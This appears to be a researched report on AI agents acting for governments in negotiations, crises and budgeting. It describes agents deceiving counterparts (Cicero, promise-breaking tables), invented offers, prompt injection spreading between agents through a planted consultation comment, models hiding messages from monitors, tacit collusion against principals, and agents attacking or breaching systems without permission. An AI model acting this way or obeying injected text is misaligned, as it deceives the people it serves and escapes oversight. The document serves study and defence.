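| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel decides within days | Partly: agents can assemble the records |
| Higher authorities respect the users' rules | The national government leaves the scheme alone | No |
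| Layers of organisation for large systems | District limits add up to a limit for the river | Yes, for the arithmetic |

Agents can keep to an agreed limit and still exhaust a shared resource if the limit is a fixed amount. In GovSim's lake, a limit of 10 tons for each of the five agents is safe when there are 100 tons of fish, but if the stock has fallen to 80 tons, the same limit empties the lake in three months. A limit of one-tenth of the current stock each would always leave half the fish, which would then double to restore the stock to its previous level.

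Reid and colleagues argue that the limits have to be part of the shared system, because an institution that tells only its own agent to hold back will lose out to those that don't. They also recommend an automatic cut-off when total use gets too high, and they would keep the trigger secret so that agents can't draw right up to it. Keeping the trigger secret would be hard to reconcile with Ostrom's condition that users help make the rules, and a government may refuse to join a scheme that can cut off its water at a level it isn't allowed to know. The districts could instead agree on a public limit with a generous safety margin.

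A cabinet could impose all of this on its own ministries. Between states, the system can refuse an upstream state's request for water, but that state can take the water anyway if its engineers still control the gates.

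## How can agents deceive, manipulate or collude?

When agents negotiate how two states share water, the upstream state's agent could seek more than its share by reporting that the reservoir is lower than it is, and the downstream state might agree to take less. An outsider who wanted the talks to fail could plant text that changes what one of the agents does. The two agents could also make a deal that satisfies their instructions but harms the farmers. Checking the counterpart's figures would help with the false report, but not with planted text or with agents that work together against the people they serve.

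### What agents do in a game of broken promises

Much of the evidence on agents that deceive a counterpart comes from the board game Diplomacy. Up to seven players negotiate, often in private, and then submit their moves simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their promises. A player needs 18 of the board's 34 supply centres to win, so players need allies early and have a reason to betray them later.

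In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and ranked in the top 10 per cent of regular players in an online Diplomacy league. Meta described it as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* and disagreed. Playing as France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England it would help defend the area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Cicero also explained a ten-minute outage by telling a player it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a system regularly produces false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own.

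In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this happens. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and Cicero won 20. Software that compared the moves players promised with the moves they made flagged a broken promise in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people.

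Both accounts can be right. Park and colleagues show that Cicero could deceive, but a few striking examples can't show how often it did. The software recognised only promises about specific moves, so it would have missed a false alliance. It was also wrong about roughly half of the broken promises it flagged.

The players in those 24 games knew they faced a machine but had to guess which opponents it controlled. By their own account, they lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2 per cent of those to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. An institution that sends an agent to talks might therefore hear more lies than one that sends a diplomat.

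Cicero's developers trained it for this one game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets general-purpose language models play without special training. They tracked four models' promises over eight games each, using GPT-4o to identify each promise and judge whether the next set of moves kept it. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 51.2 per cent, with the other two in between. The table shows the percentage broken for each kind of promise.

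| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support the other's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have most limited their freedom. But these promises also required the model to issue a correct order on the next turn, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders in the main tests, so some apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. The judge was also imperfect, and its judgements agreed only moderately when the researchers repeated them on 50 messages.

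Even accurate figures would be weak evidence about real diplomacy. Only one player can win the game, the rules allow lying, and many people play it because they enjoy a well-timed betrayal. Players also don't have to deal with the people they cheated after the game ends. In the reservoir talks, both sides can gain, and they will need each other again next summer. The game is more like a dispute in which one betrayal could bring a permanent advantage, such as the contest over the gas field. It shows that models can make false promises when doing so is rewarded, but a foreign ministry can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would.

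### Lies that nobody ordered

Suppose downstream's officials tell their agent to get the lowest price it can. The agent tells upstream that a desalination company has offered the same water for 30 million, although no such company exists. The officials neither asked for this lie nor forbade it.

Reid and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a principal specifies and what its agent does during negotiations. An agent doesn't know an institution's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them. In simulations, agents have bargained in bad faith. An agent might exaggerate how much it needs a shared resource, or claim to have finished work it hasn't done. It might also keep its word in many small deals and break it when the stakes are highest. For example, after twenty-nine honest agreements about canals, the upstream party would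 have little reason to check the thirtieth.

A mandate that only tells the agent to be honest doesn't settle some hard cases. Human negotiators often say they can't go above 50 when they could go to 60, and experienced counterparts allow for that. An invented offer or a false river reading is more serious, because the upstream party may rely on it and later try to have the treaty set aside for fraud. Officials could let the agent refuse to discuss its limit but forbid it from stating any fact it can't trace to a document.

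Reid and colleagues also suggest that the two sides write standards of conduct into their agreement and allow time to cancel large commitments. A shared record of each agent's past behaviour could also help, but only if an agent with a bad record can't return under a new name.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An agent that has behaved well for months can start to misbehave after reading one document that contains injected instructions. In the MIT competition, an agent used this technique, called prompt injection, to obtain its counterparts' final offers. An attacker can also instruct the targeted agent to pass the injected instructions on to other agents.

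Suppose a mining company wants the water released in September instead of July. It submits a comment to downstream's public consultation, with a hidden instruction for any AI system to recommend September and copy the instruction into whatever it writes. Downstream's agent summarises the comments and sends the summary to upstream's agent, which uses it in a briefing for the river commission. Agents at all three institutions may now favour September, though upstream and the commission never received the original comment. An error from a misread gauge can spread the same way by accident, but the company planted this one deliberately and designed it to spread.

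In 2024, Lee and Tiwari used the term "prompt infection" for a malicious instruction that spreads from one AI agent to another. Other researchers have warned that an infected agent could reword the instruction before passing it on, much as some computer viruses change their code to avoid detection.

People already leave such instructions where agents will find them. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian institute Simula, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the network's first days in January 2026 and found 506 attempts at prompt injection in 72 hours. Reid and colleagues attribute 60 near-identical posts to one account. Many of the attempts were crude, such as requests to vote for a post or follow an account.

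The report concludes that this kind of manipulation is effective, but the 506 are attempts, and the researchers did not measure how many agents obeyed. A ministry's consultation page may also attract far fewer attempts than a new network full of unsupervised agents. Still, if one in forty public comments contained a hidden instruction, a filter that caught 95 per cent of those would miss about one in every 1,000 comments. One could be enough to cause harm if the agent that reads it can message other institutions.

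Filtering should therefore be only one of several defences. Reid and colleagues recommend the following:

- One agent reads untrusted text and rewrites it in its own words for the agent that negotiates. The first agent has no power to send messages or change records, so an instruction that takes it over can do little directly.
- Agents communicate only through approved channels that people monitor. Security researchers at Zenity Labs used an injected instruction to make an agent open a new chat connection, after which it took messages from a program they controlled.
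- Every piece of text carries a label that shows where it came from, even after other agents have summarised it. Upstream could then trace the September recommendation back to the mining company's comment.
- Institutions test their agents together, with one deliberately compromised, because a test of a single agent can't show how far an instruction would spread.

Rewriting the other side's draft is awkward in treaty talks because changing "shall release" to "should release" removes the obligation. The negotiating agent therefore needs the exact wording. Officials could give it the original text but require a person to approve anything the agent sends after reading it. They should also check the document again if it can change. A flaw in Moltbook let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so someone could add an instruction to a post that had previously been safe.

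These defences look for text that gives orders. They won't stop a mining company from submitting a hundred well-written but misleading arguments for September, and a democratic government probably shouldn't want its software to discard those arguments.

### Whose interests does the supplier serve?

The company that supplies the model can influence an agent without planting anything in the agent's documents, because it decides how to train the model, when to update it and whether to keep selling it. If the agent runs on the company's computers, the company may also be able to read the mandate. Reid and colleagues note that some suppliers place their own engineers inside a customer's organisation to adapt the agent. If upstream and downstream used the same supplier, its records might contain upstream's minimum of 20 and downstream's ceiling of 60.

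If the supplier is from a rival state, its government could also order it to hand over those records or alter the model. Researchers have tested models for national bias, though mostly by asking for judgements instead of having them negotiate. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) asked models which country had acted more justifiably in each of 79 disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. The researchers then asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only results where the bias was consistent across both questions. They trace the bias to post-training, when a company adjusts how a model responds after it has learned from large amounts of text. The language of the question amplified the bias, so a government should test a model in the languages its negotiators will use.

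Models don't always favour their supplier's home country. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models cast simulated votes at the United Nations. In a ranking of 200 delegations by how closely they agreed with Google's Gemini, the United States came 181st. *PowerBench* (2026) tested when 24 models refuse requests that would shift power, and found a bias against the United States for some kinds of request and in its favour for others.

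Stating the user's nationality also had mixed effects. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that it moved answers about international conflicts towards the user's country in 12 to 33 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and away from that country in 7 to 23 per cent.

An explicit instruction to take a side can matter much more. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to choose between national accounts of historical events. When told in French to answer as a Chinese patriot, models from Russia, China and the United States chose China's account over Britain's in 84 to 100 per cent of cases. This suggests that an agent with a clear mandate will usually argue for its principal, whoever built it. But it is easier to observe whether an agent argues for its principal than whether it accepts a slightly worse deal than it could have got.

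Researchers could test for bias directly by having models from several countries negotiate the reservoir deal with the same figures, changing only the names of the two states. This should reveal a general bias, but it might miss a deliberate one, since a hostile supplier could train a model to bargain normally in every test and make concessions only in talks about a particular border.

Telling officials where a model comes from may not protect them from being persuaded by it. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that labelling a model as foreign made people trust it less as a social partner, but made no significant difference to how much it changed their attitudes.

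A government can run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which keeps its negotiating mandate private and prevents the supplier from changing the model during the talks. It would still have to trust the model's original training. A small state that can't do this could follow Balakrishnan's example and give a rented agent only public material.

### When agents cooperate at someone else's expense

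Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as cooperation, usually secret, between two or more parties at the expense of others. Collusion can be open (or explicit), where the parties discuss what they will do, or tacit, where they watch and adapt to each other's actions without exchanging messages.

The best-known evidence of collusion comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software spread from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an early version of a study of these stations, in which margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three stations. The pricing programs did not use language models and could not communicate directly. Apparently each had learned that cutting its price brought no lasting gain because its rivals would follow.

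Ministries compete for money. Suppose the energy and agriculture ministries each ask the treasury for 10 million a year more than they need, and the treasury gives a ministry 2 million for exposing such padding in the other's request. If energy's agent challenges agriculture's request while its own goes unchallenged, energy gets an extra 12 million this year. Agriculture's agent then retaliates, and from next year each agent exposes the other ministry's padding, so each ministry gets only 2 million extra. Over two years, energy gets an extra 14 million by challenging and 20 million if both agents stay silent. The agents could learn to stay silent without exchanging a message, and the treasury would lose 20 million a year. It would also lose the benefit that Tirole sees in having ministries with conflicting aims.

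Open collusion between public bodies would look like a trade in favours. An environment agency's agent might offer to accept a late safety report on a dam if the energy ministry's agent supports its request for more staff. Each agent gets something its principal wants, though neither minister has approved the exchange.

Officials trade favours too, and they often reach good agreements by linking two issues. Here, though, the environment agency's agent gave away a safety check meant to protect the town below the dam. A government could require agents to send any deal that links separate matters to an official who is responsible for both. States could do similar harm to a neighbour if those upstream and downstream agreed on a water release that dried out a third state's wetlands, and neither would have broken its mandate.

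Reading the agents' messages should reveal the offer about the safety report, unless the agents hide it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model concealed a message for another in ordinary text. GPT-4 got its message past an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18 per cent. Both models are old, and the researchers had told them to hide messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face without permission.

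Reid and colleagues suggest restricting agents to structured messages, which leave less room for side deals. They also recommend reviewing the agents' written reasoning and testing whether they behave differently when told that nobody is watching. They warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor flags, since the agents could learn to collude in ways it can't detect.

If two ministries' agents stopped challenging each other's budgets without discussing it, a review of their messages would not reveal this. The ministries would have little reason to investigate, because both would be getting more money. The treasury or a national audit office would have to look at the results, for example by comparing how often ministries questioned each other's requests before and after they began using agents.

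## Do AI agents make crises between governments more dangerous?

When two ministries misread each other, they lose time and money, but two armed states that misread each other in a crisis may start a war that neither wanted. Political scientists call such a confrontation crisis bargaining, because each side tries to get better terms by showing that it would rather fight than give in. Each side sends signals, such as moving warships or recalling an ambassador, and must interpret the other's, often within hours. Fearon's work suggests that this is hard because a bluffing state can send many of the same signals as one that is willing to fight.

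AI agents could make a crisis worse if the models they run on tend to recommend threats and force. Even cautious models could do harm if automation on both sides left officials too little time to decide.

### What a day's delay is worth

Suppose state B, which still disputes the gas field with state A, sees A's warships leave port. Out of 1,000 weeks in such a dispute, A would be preparing an attack in 50. Its ships would leave port in all 50 of those weeks, but they would also leave for exercises in 190 of the 950 peaceful weeks. B would therefore see the ships leave in 240 weeks, and A would be preparing an attack in 50 of them, or about 21 per cent. If B's policy is to strike first whenever it puts the risk of attack above 15 per cent, it would strike when it sees the ships leave.

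If B waits a day, it can see whether A's hospital ships have followed. Suppose they stay in port in 171 of the 190 exercise weeks but in only 5 of the 50 attack weeks. If B sees them in port, the risk of an attack falls to 5 in 176, or about 3 per cent, and B holds its fire.

Now suppose A's agents can plan and launch a strike within minutes. B's officials then have ten minutes instead of a day, and have to act on the 21 per cent even if neither side's software is aggressive. A's officials can work this out, which gives them a reason to hurry too.

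Automation could also help. If B's agent could find the hospital ships in satellite images within five minutes, officials would get most of the benefit of waiting a day. The danger depends on whether agents speed up attacks more than they speed up checking.

The evidence on decision time is mostly expert opinion. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports that Tong Zhao of Princeton University thinks military planners would have stronger reasons to rely on AI if they had very little time to decide. Experiments have mostly tested what the models themselves choose.

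### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

An early experiment put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues reported that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

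Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

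The models often misled each other. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further at higher levels. The models also misread each other. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

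After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

### What the 95 per cent counts

Jacobs writes that at least one side chose to deploy tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead uses the figure for nuclear threats, as does *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a response to the headlines.

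In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached what he calls "tactical use" in 95 per cent. But he counted every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards as use, and two of those options are worded as threats. One is to target major cities and demand surrender, and the other is to prepare a strategic strike as a last warning. Payne notes that states made strategic threats without prior nuclear use three times, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower than 95 per cent.

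Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the software escalated it to all-out war, because Payne had built in random accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. The software caused these accidents, although Jacobs describes them as choices that went beyond the models' own reasoning.

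The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, players were told that whoever hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Human players trying to win might well have launched nuclear weapons too.

Payne responds to the related criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently from one another when given the same text. In one game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. These differences are good evidence that the choice of model matters. But every game used the same rule about territory, so the comparison can't show how often the models would have used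 nuclear weapons without that rule.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the level counted as use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so this doesn't show what happens when officials have ten minutes to decide. Some of the scenarios with deadlines also put the state's survival at stake, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects.

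The models may also have been imitating their training text, which Payne points out includes Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. Or they may have responded as players do in a game where nobody really dies. Either explanation would make the simulations a poor forecast of a real crisis, but neither is very reassuring, because a ministry's adviser built on the same model would have the same training and would receive a real crisis as a written briefing much like a scenario. League and Dawson (2026) ran another wargame between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and the full title of their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, includes the answer "We Don't Know".

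### The same model in three tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

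Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. This test, Payne's games and a third experiment, described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all included GPT-5.2.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
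| Payne | Play a crisis of up to 40 turns against a rival | Level counted as use in 9 of 14 games |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Decide whether to launch, in several languages | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because a small chance of nuclear use at each decision adds up over a game. Payne's games averaged 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would have happened at least once in 47 per cent of games. Differences in the scenarios, rules and available options probably explain the rest of the gap. A ministry therefore can't use one published score to predict how a model would behave in its own crisis room.

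A government can't rely on asking a model once. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Two departments could ask the same model the same question and bring the cabinet opposite advice, or an official could keep asking until she got the answer she wanted.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. India had one of the lowest rates, so if India and Pakistan consulted the same model in a crisis, Pakistan's officials would probably see nuclear options more often than India's. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional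 attack.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found instead that models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B escalated significantly more than the other models. Together, the two results suggest that how a country is treated can change with the model and the question. They don't contradict each other, because the earlier benchmark used older models and covered foreign policy more broadly.

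Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human players, so none of this shows that models are more dangerous than people, who also escalate. The nearest comparison between the two is a 2024 US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, which had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses in that game could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. Repeating that comparison with current models would be more useful than another tournament between models alone.

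### Changing the instructions

In some models, changing the language of the prompt greatly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that across two scenarios, three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 runs in English and 5 of 180 in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, but five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in nearly every condition regardless of language.

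*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple ways to reduce escalation that users could apply without much expertise, and the early results were promising. The experiment used only one small model, which the researchers chose because it had no safety training and they expected it to escalate more.

Wording can also make some models more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues added warnings that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4 points. The other five models showed no significant change. An official who writes a dramatic briefing could therefore get more aggressive advice without intending to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that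 no current method can verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### When a person makes the decision

No government has said it lets a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of that decision. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

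He added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during its raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Rivera and colleagues had warned that officials might come to act on a model's proposals with little thought, effectively leaving the decisions to the model.

An agent can influence a decision through the options it lists, even when officials reject most of them. Suppose country B's agent prepares three options in response to country A's warships, and one is a nuclear threat. B's minister may choose a conventional blockade because it looks moderate beside the threat, although she would have telephoned A if that had been on the list. With ten minutes to decide, she is unlikely to ask what the agent left out.

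### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Such an agreement would be much broader, since command and control also includes the systems that warn leaders of an attack. If only the decision is reserved for humans, a president could still approve an agent's recommendation that nobody had time to check.

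The accord followed difficult talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024, where Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally saw American proposals for limits as a trap.

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text says "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text says "AI incidents". The difference may only reflect a preference in wording, but officials will need a shared definition before they can say which incidents require a call.

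Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

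Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other. He also expected them to share methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

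A call could prevent a war if one side's agent had acted by mistake and the other side believed the explanation. In Payne's games, only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one, and models sometimes reasoned that they could exploit the confusion. A government could likewise call a deliberate cyberattack an accident. Showing the agent's logs would make an honest explanation easier to believe, but the logs might reveal how the country's systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

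## How can officials keep control of agents that work across institutions?

An incident channel helps after an agent has caused alarm. Officials would rather prevent the incident, but they may control only one of the agents involved. In the reservoir talks, the downstream ministry can switch off its own agent at any time, but it can't switch off the upstream agent, read that agent's records or find out its instructions. How much more the ministry can do depends mostly on whether anyone has authority over both sides.

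### Who can impose a control

The framework the Australian government published in August 2026 sorts controls by who can put them in place. Reid and colleagues call its three tiers singular governance (one organisation controls every agent), federated governance (several organisations share rules) and open environments (there is no common authority). The table matches each tier with the kind of relationship between governments it most resembles.

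| | Ministries under one cabinet | Governments in a federation | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest tier | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
| Who can make both sides adopt a control | The cabinet | The two sides, by agreement | Nobody |
| Agents that officials can stop | All of them | Their own, though a shared system may suspend others | Their own |
| Logs they can read | All of them | Their own, plus any that the agreement covers | Their own |
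| What they can test | Both agents together | Both agents together, if the other side takes part | Their own agent against an imitation of the other |

States can move to a stronger tier by agreeing on rules. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same framework.

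Ministries can also fall into a weaker tier than the constitution suggests. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, even a single team. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A president can order two agencies to link their agents' logs, but the order achieves little if their systems identify agents differently.

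Reid and colleagues see two options where no shared rules exist. An institution can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal only with agents that meet them. The first option seems more realistic for rival states. Upstream's agent might exchange gauge readings and draft text but have no means of accepting an offer.

They also recommend treating every unknown counterpart as hostile, because agents are poor at spotting a dishonest one. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70 per cent of games, whereas the two sides are roughly even when competent humans play.

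### One deal, from opening offer to signature

Suppose the upstream and downstream governments belong to a federation and agree on shared rules over the winter, before either is short of water. The rules define terms such as "deadline", name a panel to settle disputes and set out what to do if something goes wrong.

In February, engineers connect the two agents in a closed test system and have them negotiate over an invented river. They delay some messages, corrupt a gauge reading and shut down one side's drafting agent halfway through. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults like these because agents that pass their own tests can still fail together. Downstream could run a similar test alone, but it would have to guess how upstream's agent works.

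In May, downstream's agent opens the talks with an offer of 30 million. The message carries a digital signature, made with a secret key that only this agent has. It also includes a certificate from the downstream ministry, which confirms that the agent acts for the ministry, names the official responsible and lists what the agent may do. Upstream's software can check all this in a moment, as long as downstream keeps a reliable public list of valid certificates. Each running copy of the agent needs its own certificate, because otherwise nobody could tell which copy made the offer.

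Withdrawing a certificate is harder than issuing one. Reid and colleagues point out that without a central provider, an issuer has no reliable way to warn everyone who might still accept a withdrawn certificate. Current decentralised systems make certificates expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months. For two weeks of talks, though, a certificate that expires every night could be useful, because an official would have to review the agent's mandate each morning before renewing the certificate. Even a valid certificate shows only who sent an offer, and an agent that has picked up an injected instruction can still sign messages.

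As the agents bargain, each government logs its own agent's actions and signs the entries. Both logs use the same message numbers and clock, so investigators can combine them later. Each entry also contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

Suppose upstream's log shows an offer of 52 on Thursday and downstream's shows 48. Upstream can produce the signed message for 52. Downstream's officials can then search their own log to see whether the negotiating agent or the drafting agent changed the figure. The signatures make it hard for upstream to deny later that it made a claim, but they don't prove that the claim is true. Upstream could still sign a false record of when its gates opened.

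After sorting this out, the agents settle on a price of 48. Before either accepts, software on each side looks up the current mandate. Downstream's ceiling is still 60, so the price passes. If heavy rain had halved the ceiling to 30 that week, this check would have stopped the deal, and downstream could have run the check without upstream's help. The agents then exchange a form that states the price, volume, date and definitions, so that officials can see whether both sides have agreed to the same thing. This second check works only if upstream takes part.

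The deal takes effect after three days. Until then, either side can cancel, and upstream keeps the gates shut. Missing the lower ceiling would have cost downstream 13 million, as in the earlier example. If one deal in ten contained a mistake that large and officials caught every one, the wait would save an average of 1.3 million per deal. In May the farmers can spare three days. In July each day might cost them 1 million in lost crops, so the wait would cost 3 million, more than it saved. Upstream might also use the three days to look for a better price for its electricity and then cancel. The rules could limit cancellation to listed reasons, such as an outdated mandate.

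On the second day, downstream's officials discover that their drafting agent has sent a file containing farmers' names to upstream. The incident plan specifies whom they must call, how quickly, and who may suspend both agents. Reid and colleagues want participants to agree on such a plan in advance because downstream can't retrieve the file by itself. Upstream's officials delete the file and sign a record of the deletion, which downstream has to take on trust. The responsible ministers sign the agreement the next day.

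If the two governments had been rival states with no shared rules, the downstream government could still have looked up its own mandate, kept its own log and waited three days before signing. Every other safeguard needed the upstream government's cooperation.

### How much can people review?

The waiting period is useful only if somebody checks the deal during it, and American officials disagree about how much checking they can do. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* quotes Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the Department of Transportation, including one that regulates trucks and buses and handles about 500,000 inspections a year. Saini wants agents to request documents and take over other low-risk tasks, and said that otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor".

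Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because cuts have left too few staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended the practice, saying that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for what happens. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her department would never take people "out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid said it would never replace people.

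These officials disagree less than it seems. An agency could keep all its employees, as Swygert wants, and still let agents act without approval. Saini would hand over only "benign" decisions to agents, and Rojas would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. They have to settle which actions need a person's approval beforehand.

Reviewing every inspection also takes money. Half a million inspections a year is about 2,000 per working day, so a ten-minute review of each would occupy about 42 people full time. An agency with the budget could hire them, but Rojas says his department doesn't have it.

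More reviewers would not guarantee better reviews. Reid and colleagues describe how people who approve a long series of machine decisions start to trust the output too much, get tired and approve by reflex. Over time they can also lose the skill to judge the work. These effects are well studied, but Reid and colleagues give no error rate that a ministry could plan with. An error rate from truck inspections would be a poor guide to the rate for reviewing treaty clauses.

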